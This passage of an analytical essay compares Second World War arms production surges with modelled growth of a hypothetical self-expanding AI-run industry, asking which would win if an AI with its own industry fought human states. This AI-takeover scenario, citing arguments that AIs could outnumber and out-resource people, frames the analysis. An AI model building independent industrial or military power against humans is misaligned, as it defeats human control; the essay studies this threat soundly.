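# Wartime production surges and the growth of AI-run industry: who would win a production race?

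## What is being compared, and in what units?

In the large wars of the twentieth century, governments multiplied their output of aircraft, tanks and ships within a few years, mostly by turning existing factories, workers and materials over to arms. More recently, a small group of researchers has studied industrial growth without human workers, in which artificial intelligence directs robots that build factories, and the factories build more robots. They estimate that such an industry would double in size about once a year. If an AI with its own industry fought human states, and those states mobilised their factories as the United States did in 1942, which side would outproduce the other?

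One intuition is that states would win, because people have multiplied arms output several-fold in a single year before and would presumably do it again under a mortal threat. Another is that the AI would win, because its output would eventually overtake theirs if it kept doubling after theirs stopped. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs with merely human-level skills could come to outnumber people and have more resources than they do.

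Both intuitions are sound within limits and don't contradict each other, but they rest on different quantities. The wartime figures usually describe the yearly output of one product over a few years, starting from a low level. The AI figures describe a whole industry that nobody has built. Putting the two on one scale takes some arithmetic and care about what the figures measure.

### Growth multiple and doubling time

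The growth multiple is output in one year divided by output in the year before. A plant that makes 1,000 engines one year and 1,500 the next has a growth multiple of 1.5. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. To get from one to the other, call the multiple *m*. After *t* years of steady growth, a starting output *Q* has become *Q* × *m*^*t*. Set that equal to 2*Q*, solve for *t*, and convert years to months:

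doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *m*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, give American fighter production in the Second World War a multiple of 2.8 a year. Since ln 2 is 0.693 and ln 2.8 is 1.030, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.030, or 8.1 months. In the other direction, a doubling time of *T* months corresponds to a multiple of 2^(12/*T*).

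| Growth multiple per year | Increase over the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 87 months |
| 1.5 | 50% | 20.5 months |
| 2 | 100% | 12 months |
| 2.8 | 180% | 8.1 months |
| 4 | 300% | 6 months |

On this scale, wartime fighter production grew faster than an AI-run industry that doubles once a year. The case for the AI side therefore has to rest on how long each kind of growth lasts and how much of the economy it covers.

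Growth figures follow different conventions, and confusing them causes mistakes. Models of automated growth often use a continuous annual rate, *r*, for which the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / *r*. A rate of 0.5 per year means a doubling every 16.6 months, and a rate of 0.69 means a doubling every year, which is annual growth of 100 per cent, not 69. Denain and Rivière instead report a ratio of growth multiples, finding that wartime and similar shocks sped up production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. For fighters, the shock raised the annual growth multiple from 1.25 to 2.8, and 2.8 divided by 1.25 is 2.2. Reading 2.2 as the growth multiple itself would understate the surge.

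Calendar-year totals can also mislead. A plant that opens on 1 October and makes 100 shells a day produces 9,200 in its first calendar year and 36,500 in its second. Its annual output almost quadruples even though its daily output stays the same.

### Yearly output and accumulated stock

Suppose an air force owns 1,000 aircraft, and its suppliers deliver 100 new ones this year and 280 the next. Output has a growth multiple of 2.8. If no aircraft are lost, the fleet grows from 1,000 to 1,100 and then to 1,380, so its growth multiple in the second year is about 1.25. Both numbers are correct, so a writer could make the same build-up look dramatic or feeble by choosing which one to report.

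Real robot statistics also distinguish new installations from the total number in operation. The International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before, while the number in operation rose 9 per cent to 5 million. That is an increase of roughly 410,000, so the remaining 190,000 or so installations presumably replaced machines that went out of service. In a war, the destruction of equipment would make the gap between what a side produces and how much its stock grows much wider.

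The literature on AI and industry uses both measures. Denain and Rivière calculate doubling times from yearly production. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an influential research note from Forethought, counts the robots in existence and puts their most recent doubling at six years. The choice hardly matters for an industry that has been growing steadily for a while. Yearly outputs of 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 give accumulated totals of 100, 300, 700, 1,500 and 3,100, and by the end the total is doubling at almost the same pace as the output. The choice matters much more in the first years of a surge, when new output is added to an old stock or to almost no stock at all. The famous wartime multiples come from those years.

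"Overtaking" can mean producing more each year or having the larger arsenal. Armies fight with the equipment they have and replace losses from current production. A side that starts behind and catches up in yearly output will still have the smaller arsenal for some time, unless it has lost much less equipment.

### One product and a whole economy

Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units of goods a year, of which 10 are arms. The government converts some car plants, and the next year arms output rises to 28 while output of everything else falls by 18. Arms have a growth multiple of 2.8, but the economy's is 1 because its total output has not changed. Arms output could not keep growing at that rate for long, because after four more years it would reach 1,721 units, more than the economy's total output.

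The one-year doubling estimates, by contrast, cover all the industries that a machine economy needs, from mines and power stations to machine tools. Comparing 2.8 for fighters with 2 for an entire economy is a bit like comparing how quickly a household can raise its spending on food with how quickly it can raise its income. The comparison can also understate how fast an AI could increase weapons production. An AI whose total industry doubled once a year could, for a while, raise its weapons output much faster than that, also by converting plants that had been making something else.

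"The economy doubles" is an imprecise phrase, because sectors can double at different times. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* models the United States sector by sector after full automation. In the model, machinery and primary metals double within months, while electricity takes years. The paper therefore rejects the idea of a single date on which the economy doubles. It uses electricity as the best single proxy for the economy's overall size, since every other industry needs it.

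Money is a poor unit for measuring this kind of growth. If a factory makes ten times as many robots and sells each for a tenth of the old price, its sales have not grown. Binder therefore measures physical output, which seems clearly right for a question about war, and does not convert it to gross domestic product, arguing that full automation would upend the prices on which any conversion depends.

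### Small bases and large ones

Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (November 2026) reported that PrimeBOT, a maker of humanoid robots, had raised its daily assembly capacity from 10 robots to 240 in 37 days, doubling about every eight days. Nobody expects that rate to last, since a year of it would take capacity from 10 robots a day to about 400 trillion. A line that makes 10 robots a day can grow 24-fold by hiring people and buying parts that other firms already produce in bulk, but it can no longer grow that way once it uses a large share of all available parts.

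The same caution applies to the humanoid industry as a whole. Denain and Rivière estimate production at about 16,000 in 2025, on a trend of doubling every six months. That is a growth multiple of 4, and implies an increase of some 12,000 robots over the previous year. Installations of ordinary industrial robots grew by only 11 per cent, but that was an increase of about 60,000. Denain and Rivière call the humanoid trend "probably anomalous", partly because going from a few hundred units to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and partly because most buyers so far want the machines for research or publicity. Growth has continued since, though the industry is still small by the standards of carmaking. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, which relays figures from the market analysts Counterpoint Research, puts shipments at more than 38,000 in the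 first three quarters of 2026.

A small base therefore inflates the growth multiple, for wartime weapons programmes as much as for robots, but it is also a handicap in a race. An industry one hundredth the size of its rival must double between six and seven times to draw level, even if the rival doesn't grow. The estimates for AI-run industry assume, in effect, that once growth is under way, the doubling time does not lengthen as the base gets larger. The second intuition rests mostly on that assumption, which evidence from very small production lines cannot support.

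### Surge and compounding growth

A surge is a rapid rise in the output of particular goods that comes mostly from redirecting existing plants, workers and materials. An economy's surge ceiling is the most arms it can produce through such redirection. In compounding growth, producers use output to build more capacity, so each doubling makes the next one possible.

A workshop with 100 identical machines can illustrate both. Each machine can spend a year making either weapons or half of another machine. At first, 10 machines make weapons and the rest make household goods. If the owner moves 80 more machines to weapons, weapons output rises ninefold within the year, but it can then rise only slightly further, because the ceiling is ten times the starting level. Suppose instead that the owner sets all 100 machines to making machines, and the new ones start work at the end of each year. The workshop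 has 150 machines after one year, 225 after two and 1,139 after six. If it then switched to weapons, it could make more than eleven times as many per year as the original 100 machines could. But it would have made no weapons for six years, and an owner facing attack might not have that long. Any side that relies on compounding growth in a war faces this choice between making arms now and building the capacity to make more later.

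The second workshop follows the same mathematics as a toy economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, where capital produces more capital at a constant rate and all of the new capital goes to work at once. The total therefore grows exponentially at that same rate. At a rate of 0.5 per year, it doubles every 16.6 months. The workshop takes 20.5 months to double because its new machines sit idle until the end of the year. Delays between starting on new capacity and using it lengthen the doubling time but do not stop the compounding.

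Both humans and AIs could surge production or grow it by compounding. Human economies compound slowly, since a new factory is of little use without people to work in it. Human states at war also build new plants as well as converting old ones. The American synthetic rubber industry, one of Denain and Rivière's cases, grew from almost nothing in four years. An AI that controlled a large civilian industry could also convert it at the start of a war. Still, most of the historical cases relied heavily on redirecting existing industry. Denain and Rivière note that in the Second World War, car factories switched to military vehicles, and output climbed for years, then fell sharply once demand disappeared.

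### AI-run industry, which does not yet exist

An AI-run industry consists of mines, power plants, factories and robots that AI systems direct and that need no human labour to operate or expand. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a demanding test for something very close to this in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Under her test, an AI population is self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died, which would mean keeping the power on, repairing its buildings, mining quartz and turning it into new chips. No single machine needs to be able to copy itself. Forethought points out that a more likely arrangement is an array of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, and only the array as a whole reproduces. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid growth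 that might follow once machines can do all the work of making more machines.

Nothing close to a self-expanding AI-run industry exists as of December 2026. Binder, who expects such growth to be fast once it begins, says the factories and machines for it have yet to be built. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. Lee, who thinks self-sufficiency is probably decades away, did not dispute the number. Today's robots are also far from what such an industry would need. Reuters, in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), described a training centre in southern China where a novice instructor might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement out of a humanoid, and an experienced one 50.

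The wartime figures are therefore counts of finished aircraft and tanks, while the figures for AI-run industry come from models. It is uncertain how far the wartime cases apply to modern weapons and economies. The models use present-day data on what factories cost and produce, and assume that machines can take over every job. There is no observed case against which to check their results. The current boom in robot production is not such a case, because people design the robots, build the plants and staff the lines, and Denain and Rivière assume throughout their projections that people will go on doing so.

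## How fast did arms production grow in the Second World War?

In 1939 American factories built 2,141 military aircraft, about a quarter as many as German factories did. In 1941 they built more than Germany, and in 1944 they built 96,318. These figures come from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, which also has annual totals for Britain, Germany and Japan. The fighter figures below are from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a section of the Army Air Forces' wartime statistics. The Soviet figures and the German tank figures are from *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* by the economic historian Mark Harrison (2000).

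| Output | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | 2,141 | 6,086 | 19,433 | 47,836 | 85,898 | 96,318 |
| The same, airframe weight in million pounds | – | 24.6 | 90.5 | 314.8 | 758.8 | 1,101.1 |
| US fighters | – | 1,689 | 4,421 | 10,780 | 24,005 | 38,895 |
| US heavy bombers | – | 61 | 313 | 2,576 | 9,485 | 16,045 |
| British aircraft | 7,940 | 15,049 | 20,094 | 23,672 | 26,263 | 26,461 |
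| German aircraft | 8,295 | 10,826 | 11,776 | 15,556 | 25,527 | 39,807 |
| Japanese aircraft | 4,467 | 4,768 | 5,088 | 8,861 | 16,693 | 28,180 |
| Soviet combat aircraft | – | 8,300 | 12,400 | 21,700 | 29,900 | 33,200 |
| Soviet tanks and self-propelled guns | – | 2,800 | 6,600 | 24,700 | 24,000 | 29,000 |
| German tanks and self-propelled guns | – | 2,200 | 3,800 | 6,200 | 10,700 | 18,300 |

The Soviet aircraft figures exclude trainers and transports, so only their growth, not their level, can be compared with the rows above. In 1945 the United States built another 46,001 aircraft before production wound down in August.

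### Aircraft by number and by weight

Counting aircraft understates the American surge because the aircraft were getting bigger. The average airframe weighed less than 3,500 pounds at the beginning of 1941 and almost 11,000 by the end of 1944. From 1940 to 1944, the number of aircraft built per year rose 16-fold, while their total airframe weight rose 45-fold. *The Production Record* treats weight as the more accurate index, which seems right for measuring industrial effort, since a four-engined bomber takes far more metal and labour than a trainer.

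The two measures differ most for 1944, when the number of aircraft produced rose by 12 per cent and their total weight by 45 per cent. This was partly because the air forces had by then trained most of the pilots they needed. Output of trainers fell from 19,942 to 7,578, according to *Aircraft and Equipment*, while output of heavy bombers rose by more than two thirds.

In Germany, by contrast, the number of aircraft built overstates the growth in output. As Allied bombing intensified, German industry concentrated on small defensive fighters, and the average airframe weight fell from about 7,000 pounds in 1941 to just over 4,000 in 1944. Germany built 56 per cent more aircraft in 1944 than in 1943, but their total weight rose by only 23 per cent. The United States built 2.4 times as many aircraft as Germany in 1944, and more than six times as much by weight.

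Annual totals also blur the timing of growth. The Army Air Forces counted how many aircraft the services accepted from the factories each month, so one January can be compared with the next. The number of American aircraft accepted in January 1941 was 4.0 times the number in January 1940. The multiples for the next three Januaries were 2.9, 1.7 and 1.7. On this evidence, the monthly number stopped doubling every year at about the time the United States entered the war, in December 1941. In the annual totals, the slowdown appears a year later, because the large rise from the 1941 total to the 1942 total came mainly from growth during 1941.

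Measured by airframe weight, though, output in January 1941, 1942, 1943 and 1944 was 2.6, 3.9, 2.4 and 2.5 times its level a year earlier. By January 1944 it was 59 times its January 1940 level. No other broad series here grew so fast for so long. Monthly acceptances peaked at a little over 9,000 aircraft in March 1944 and fell to 6,585 by December as the services cut their requirements.

### Ships and tanks

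American merchant shipbuilding started later and rose more steeply. Yards working for the government delivered a little over 1 million deadweight tons (the load a ship can carry, including its fuel) in 1941, about 8 million in 1942 and about 19 million in 1943. Deliveries then fell from 1,017 vessels totaling 10.4 million tons in the second half of 1943 to 864 vessels totaling 8.6 million tons in the first half of 1944, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1944* (1944). The report attributes the drop to a switch from the slow Liberty ship to the faster Victory ship, along with many conversions for military use. Faster ships can make more voyages in a year, so the annual carrying capacity of new ships fell less than their tonnage.

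Yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, all to one standard cargo design. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took a Baltimore yard 244 days, from laying the keel on 30 April 1941 to delivery on 30 December, with the launch after 150 days, according to the yard list on the website Shipbuilding History. Three more of the yard's early Liberty ships took between 220 and 233 days. Maritime Reporter (2014) notes that the average was down to 42 days by the middle of the war, and that some yards managed 16. The *Robert E. Peary*'s record of four and a half days was a publicity stunt, and fitting out the ship took another three days.

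Building time affects how much a yard can produce, though it is not itself a measure of output. A slipway that holds each hull for 150 days can launch two or three ships a year. If the whole ship takes 42 days to build, the same slipway can launch at least eight. Faster building could therefore have more than tripled a yard's output without any new slipways.

Tank production surged most abruptly. American factories made about 330 tanks in 1940, 4,050 in 1941, 25,000 in 1942 and 29,500 in 1943, then only 17,600 in 1944. Nearly all the growth took place in two years. Soviet tank production followed a similar pattern, even though Germany invaded in June 1941 and overran much of the country's industry. It rose almost ninefold between 1940 and 1942, dipped slightly in 1943 and recovered in 1944.

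German tank production, by contrast, grew by 60 to 75 per cent a year throughout. A monthly index of all German armaments roughly tripled between early 1942 and its peak in July 1944, doubling about every 18 months. Historians used to call this a production miracle and credit the armaments minister, Albert Speer. Harrison is sceptical because the growth rate hardly changed when Speer took over in 1942. After stagnating in 1941, German output returned to the gradual upward trend it had followed in 1939 and 1940.

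### Growth multiples and doubling times

The next table shows each series as growth multiples, with the doubling time in months in brackets. A dash in brackets means output fell or barely changed. The rows for American tanks and merchant ships use the rounded figures above.

| Output | 1939–40 | 1940–41 | 1941–42 | 1942–43 | 1943–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, number | 2.8 (8) | 3.2 (7) | 2.5 (9) | 1.8 (14) | 1.1 (73) |
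| US military aircraft, weight | | 3.7 (6) | 3.5 (7) | 2.4 (9) | 1.5 (22) |
| US fighters | | 2.6 (9) | 2.4 (9) | 2.2 (10) | 1.6 (17) |
| US heavy bombers | | 5.1 (5) | 8.2 (4) | 3.7 (6) | 1.7 (16) |
| US tanks | | 12 (3) | 6.2 (5) | 1.2 (50) | 0.6 (–) |
| US merchant ships, tonnage | | | 7 (4) | 2.4 (10) | |
| Soviet tanks | | 2.4 (10) | 3.7 (6) | 1.0 (–) | 1.2 (44) |
| Soviet combat aircraft | | 1.5 (21) | 1.8 (15) | 1.4 (26) | 1.1 (79) |
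| British aircraft | 1.9 (13) | 1.3 (29) | 1.2 (51) | 1.1 (80) | 1.0 (–) |
| German aircraft | 1.3 (31) | 1.1 (99) | 1.3 (30) | 1.6 (17) | 1.6 (19) |
| German tanks | | 1.7 (15) | 1.6 (17) | 1.7 (15) | 1.7 (15) |
| Japanese aircraft | 1.1 (128) | 1.1 (128) | 1.7 (15) | 1.9 (13) | 1.7 (16) |

Every American series and Soviet tank production more than doubled each year for two or three calendar years in a row, outpacing an AI-run industry that doubles once a year. The other five series did not double in any year, although British aircraft came close in 1940 and Japanese aircraft in 1943. So for single products, human surges have matched or beaten the pace projected for AI-run industry, but only in two of the five countries and only for two or three years (four for American airframes, by the monthly figures).

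Low starting points explain some of the difference. Britain and Germany were each building around 8,000 aircraft a year when the war began, so they had less room to multiply their output than the United States did. Harrison warns that growth rates depend heavily on how far a country had mobilised before the war and how often output was measured. But a low base did not guarantee fast growth. Japan built only about 4,500 aircraft in 1939, and its output barely changed for two years.

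The number of aircraft built annually in the United States grew 45-fold between 1939 and 1944. Doubling every year would have produced 32-fold growth, so output was still ahead of that pace in 1944, although it had nearly stopped growing. By 1945 it had fallen behind. At the rate of the first eight months of that year, the United States was building about 69,000 aircraft a year, 32 times the 1939 figure, whereas six annual doublings would have produced 64-fold growth. This comparison somewhat understates what the factories could produce, because they were making fewer aircraft in response to reduced orders from the services.

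### How the multiples shrank

In most of the rows the multiples get smaller from left to right. To describe the slowdown more exactly, Harrison took indices of total war production up to the wartime peak and fitted each with a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve of something that grows quickly at first and then approaches a limit. If *y* is output and *t* is time in years, measured from the peak, the curve is

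*y* = *k* / (1 + e^(*a* + *bt*))

where *k* is the level at which output flattens, *a* fixes when the steepest part of the curve comes, and *b*, a negative number, sets how quickly output approaches *k*. It follows from the formula that the continuous growth rate at any moment is −*b* × (1 − *y*/*k*). In other words, growth slows in proportion to how much of the final level output has already reached.

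For the United States, *b* is about −1.8. While output is a tiny fraction of its eventual level, it grows at a continuous rate of nearly 1.8 a year and doubles every 4.6 months. At half the eventual level, which the fitted curve reaches around September 1942, the growth rate has halved and the doubling time is 9.3 months. At nine tenths, the rate corresponds to a doubling time of 46 months, though output is by then too close to its eventual level to double. The curves for the Soviet Union (*b* about −1.3) and Britain (about −1.0) have the same shape but are less steep, as is Britain's curve for the First World War (about −1.6).

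The only curve that even roughly fitted Germany's production record put the actual peak, in July 1944, near the start of an enormous rise that never happened. Harrison calls this implausible and concludes that German mobilisation was a comparative failure because output approached its peak too gradually. Soviet war production was within 5 per cent of its peak by the end of 1942, about 18 months before Germany's began to level off.

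A single factory could go from first production to peak output to steep decline in under a year. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, plot monthly output of the M-20 armoured car from the archives of the Ford Motor Company. Ford started production in May 1943 and was making 400 a month by September. By the following spring output had dropped steeply, and it never returned to its peak. A growth multiple measured over that first summer would have been enormous, but it would have been no guide to the next year's output.

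### Which years to count

A single multiple for a whole surge therefore depends on the years it covers. This affects the most convenient modern summary, by Denain and Rivière, which lists four cases from the war, each with one multiple for before the shock and one for after. Their table does not date the cases, but the annual series show which years would produce most of the multiples.

| Case | Multiple before and after the shock | Doubling time after | Years that fit | Other years |
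|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters | 1.25, then 2.8 | 8 months | all US military aircraft, 1939–42 | fighters only, 1940–44: 2.2 (11 months) |
| US tanks | 2.57, then 4.47 | 6 months | 1940–43 | 1941–43: 2.7 (8 months) |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32, then 1.91 | 13 months | 1941–43 | 1940–42: 3.0 (8 months) |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0, then 4.65 | 5 months | – | – |

The growth factor of 2.8 a year for fighters doesn't match the official statistics. Between 1940 and 1944, American fighter production grew fastest in 1941, when it was 2.6 times the previous calendar year's total. Production of all military aircraft grew by an average factor of 2.8 a year from 1939 to 1942, so the fighter figure may include other aircraft. The difference is small, and fighter production alone still doubled in under a year until 1943.

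For Soviet tanks the choice of years matters much more. Measuring from 1941 to 1943 leaves out the growth of 1941 and includes the flat year of 1943, so production grew by an average of 1.91 times a year. Measuring from 1940 to 1942 gives 3.0. Both choices are reasonable, because Germany invaded halfway through 1941 and that year's output falls partly before the shock and partly after it. But the lower average obscures the jump in 1942, when production nearly quadrupled.

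The average for American tanks has the reverse problem. A yearly multiple of 4.47 over three years suggests steady growth, but the actual multiples were about 12, 6 and 1.2. A planner who projected the average forward from 1943 would have expected more than 130,000 tanks in 1944. Synthetic rubber production started from almost nothing, and its average yearly multiple of 4.65 amounts to a hundredfold increase in three years.

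These averages are still a rough guide to how fast production of one thing can rise under extreme pressure. The yearly figures are a better guide for a race that might last five or ten years, because they show the growth running out.

### The rest of the economy

In the United States, broader categories of output grew more slowly. Between 1940 and 1944, American output of heavy bombers rose 263-fold, output of all military aircraft 16-fold, and inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP) 1.6-fold. GDP grew fastest in 1941, by 16 per cent, a rate at which an economy doubles in four to five years.

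Growth in American manufacturing as a whole fell in between. Output roughly tripled from 1938 to 1943, which is an annual growth multiple of 1.25 and a doubling about every 38 months. Starting from 1938 makes this growth look faster, because that was a recession year and many factories were idle. Total manufacturing is still the fairest comparison for the estimates of AI-run industry, which also cover far more than weapons. An AI-run industry that doubled once a year would be growing about three times as fast as American manufacturing did in those years.

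Even at their peak, American purchases of aircraft, the largest item in the military budget, came to only ten per cent of pre-war GDP (Ilzetzki 2023, *Learning by Necessity*). Soviet GDP fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942, as German armies occupied the west of the country, but Soviet factories increased their output of tanks almost ninefold in the same two years.

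## Why did those surges happen, and why did they level off?

Much of the American surge was under way before the United States entered the war. From 1938, Britain and France placed large orders with American aircraft firms, which used the money to hire workers and enlarge their plants. From March 1941, the American government paid for arms for its future allies under the Lend-Lease programme. Ilzetzki traces the fighter boom of 1940 and 1941 to this demand from abroad. By June 1940, eighteen months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, engineers had also started designing nearly every aircraft that American factories later built in large numbers.

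This head start helps explain a jump in munitions output in January 1942, the month after Pearl Harbor. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) identified the jump by testing an official monthly index for sudden changes in growth. Builders put up some wartime factories in as little as 30 days, but new plants took far longer to produce in volume. Most of the extra output must therefore have come from plants and workers already in place.

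### Idle workers and converted factories

The Depression had left the United States with many idle workers. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the American build-up, puts unemployment at 5 million at the end of 1941, long after rearmament had absorbed Germany's unemployed. Ilzetzki considers the economy close to full employment by then, though he notes that economists dispute the exact rate. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that munitions output grew faster when unemployment had been higher the month before, as expected if firms were hiring the unemployed. But unemployment and output growth were both falling over the period, so the link may be partly coincidence.

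Car makers had buildings, trained workers and managers who understood mass production, and the government stopped civilian car production in February 1942. They could build army trucks on their existing lines, but when Ford began making aircraft engines, it had only about a tenth of the tools it needed. The car industry still built more than half of the country's wartime aircraft engines. For complicated weapons, then, car makers contributed people and methods more than machines.

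The methods mattered because aircraft firms had been building planes almost by hand. A visiting Ford executive compared one bomber to a tailor-made suit. During the war the firms switched to standard, interchangeable parts and moved each aircraft through a fixed sequence of simple jobs.

### New plants and the wait for output

Companies were reluctant to pay for factories they might need for only a few years, so the government's Defense Plant Corporation financed plants that private firms ran. By the end of the war, the government owned about 90 per cent of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity. Alcoa, the main aluminium producer, had drawn criticism for expanding too slowly. Once it could get contracts that offered good profits at little risk, it built new plants, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff liken the mobilisation to the California gold rush,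 in which an attractive official price was enough to draw people in.

Both new and converted plants needed machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal, so toolmakers had to expand early. Their expansion was the part of the surge most like compounding growth, because their output went into further capacity. Machine tools remained scarce enough to influence which firms got contracts. In 1940 officials weighed twelve criteria when awarding contracts, including price. By March 1942, according to Lafond and colleagues, they used three: speed of delivery, saving the best facilities for the hardest products, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery.

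Ilzetzki found that spending on aircraft factory buildings turned into working floor space about nine months later. Volume production could take much longer. Ford broke ground for its Willow Run bomber plant, near Detroit, in the spring of 1941, and for two years the plant produced almost nothing. Drawings existed for only about 80 per cent of the B-24 bomber, and many contradicted one another, so Ford redrew the whole aircraft, and the original 7,500 drawings became more than 20,000. Ford also blamed the air force's design changes for the delay. Willow Run reached full volume in 1944 and went on to build about 6,800 bombers with impressively little labour. By then the air force wanted a larger bomber, the B-29.

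Willow Run was slow even by the standards of the time, but nearly every wartime aircraft model took more than a year to get from the fifth plane to the five-hundredth.

### Steel, copper and aluminium

At first the government rationed scarce materials through priority ratings. A firm had to fill orders rated A-1 before those rated A-2. Officials gave their own projects the top rating, so in November 1941 the government had to split A-1 into ten grades. The Controlled Materials Plan was meant to end this competition for materials. Under the plan, the War Production Board, which coordinated war industry, estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminium and divided it among the army, the navy and other claimants. They passed their shares down to contractors.

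The timing of this plan makes it very unlikely that it caused the surge, although many historians have credited it with rescuing the mobilisation, as Rockoff once did. Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. Shortages were easing by then, and in the plan's first compulsory quarter the claimants passed on only 93 per cent of the ordinary steel that the board had given them. The timing doesn't show how much the earlier controls achieved, such as the halt to car production.

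### Longer hours and new workers

A plant can also produce more by running for more hours. Ilzetzki divides the hours people worked in each plant by the hours they would have worked if its busiest shift had run around the clock. This ratio was about 35 per cent in normal times and peaked at 52 per cent in the median aircraft plant at the end of 1942. Longer running hours therefore raised output by about half at most, and only for a while, because the ratio fell quickly once new plants opened and methods improved.

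Hiring contributed far more. Firms that built airframes employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943, and women eventually made up about 40 per cent of the aircraft workforce. From January 1942 to the peak, hours worked and factory floor space both grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft built grew 3.5-fold. The number built per hour worked and per unit of floor space therefore rose by about 40 per cent. The gain was much larger when measured by aircraft weight.

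### The learning curve

The usual explanation for such gains is the learning curve, the tendency of unit cost to fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described it in 1936. If *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit and *Z* is the number built so far, the cost of the latest unit is

*c* = *c*₁ × *Z*^(−*b*)

where *b* is a positive number that measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of *Z* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). When *b* is 0.322 this factor is 0.8, so every doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent.

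Suppose a plant's first bomber takes 100,000 hours of work, the second 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the 1,024th about 10,700. If the workforce supplies a million hours a month, the plant starts at a rate of 10 bombers a month and reaches 93 a month by the 1,024th. But each doubling of cumulative output raises the monthly rate by only 25 per cent, and each takes longer than the last. Going from 512 bombers to 1,024 takes about six months, reaching 2,048 takes another ten, and reaching 4,096 takes sixteen more. With a fixed workforce, learning makes output grow quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

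It is hard to tell how much of the wartime improvement came from learning. Governments send orders to plants they expect to perform well, so a productive plant accumulates experience because it is productive. Ilzetzki found that production lines with more experience had already been more productive than others during the preceding year.

To get around the problem, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. After Pearl Harbor the air force wanted bombers, but in 1943, after heavy losses, it wanted more fighters to escort them. Such decisions had little to do with any one factory's efficiency, so he predicted demand for each production line from the number of aircraft of the same broad type that all other plants built that month. The data came from archived monthly reports by 61 plants, which recorded the hours that went into the last aircraft delivered. A 1 per cent rise in demand raised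 output per hour by about a third of 1 per cent within a year.

After the same rise in demand, plants that had started the war making heavy use of their buildings and machines increased output per hour by 60 per cent more than other plants did. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". Managers in these plants passed more work to subcontractors and held down absenteeism, and they seem to have been more willing to adopt line production. A factory that looks full can therefore still produce more, although on these figures most of any increase had to come from additional labour.

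Lafond and colleagues tried to separate improvements due to experience from those that would have come with time anyway, such as know-how from other industries. In peacetime, output usually grows so steadily that experience and time rise together, and researchers can't separate their effects statistically. Wartime output shot up and then fell, which made the two effects easier to separate. The study used three sets of American data.

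| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience, after allowing for time | Share of total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Army contract prices, seven branches | 7% | 54% |

When the researchers ignored time, the first dataset gave the classic 20 per cent learning rate. The other two datasets cover a much wider range of goods and show far weaker learning, so a forecaster who applied the aircraft figure to all arms production would overestimate the learning. Contract prices even rose for the army's Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing.

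The two studies disagree about what drives the gains. Lafond and colleagues found that current output hardly mattered once they had accounted for experience and time. Ilzetzki found that the benefit of experience faded quickly once he had accounted for current output. He concedes that the effects of experience and current output are hard to separate, since a plant that gets more orders this month also gains more experience. In either case, a large increase in orders lowered costs.

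Some of the productivity gains attributed to learning had other causes. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) added new data on investment and ship quality to the best-known example, the Liberty cargo ships. According to Lafond and colleagues' summary of the paper, most of the rise in output per worker came from additional equipment. Thompson also found that shipyards achieved part of the rise by letting quality slip. Some of the wartime gain was a recovery from a poor start. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that in early 1943 American war industries were only about 75 per cent as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939.

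### The feasibility dispute of 1942

In January 1942 President Roosevelt called for 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 the next. The army and navy also had enormous programmes, and according to HistoryNet, their procurement officers often signed contracts for more than manufacturers could make with the available materials. Manufacturers responded by overstating what they needed.

Kuznets and Robert Nathan, economists at the War Production Board, asked whether the economy could carry out all of these plans at once. Kuznets raised the problem in a memorandum in March 1942. According to *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001), the two men challenged the military's demands with estimates of national output and the labour force. The test is to add up everything the programmes require and compare the total with what the country can produce after meeting essential civilian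 needs. If the programmes exceed that capacity, half-built factories and half-finished tanks tie up steel and workers that could have completed something else.

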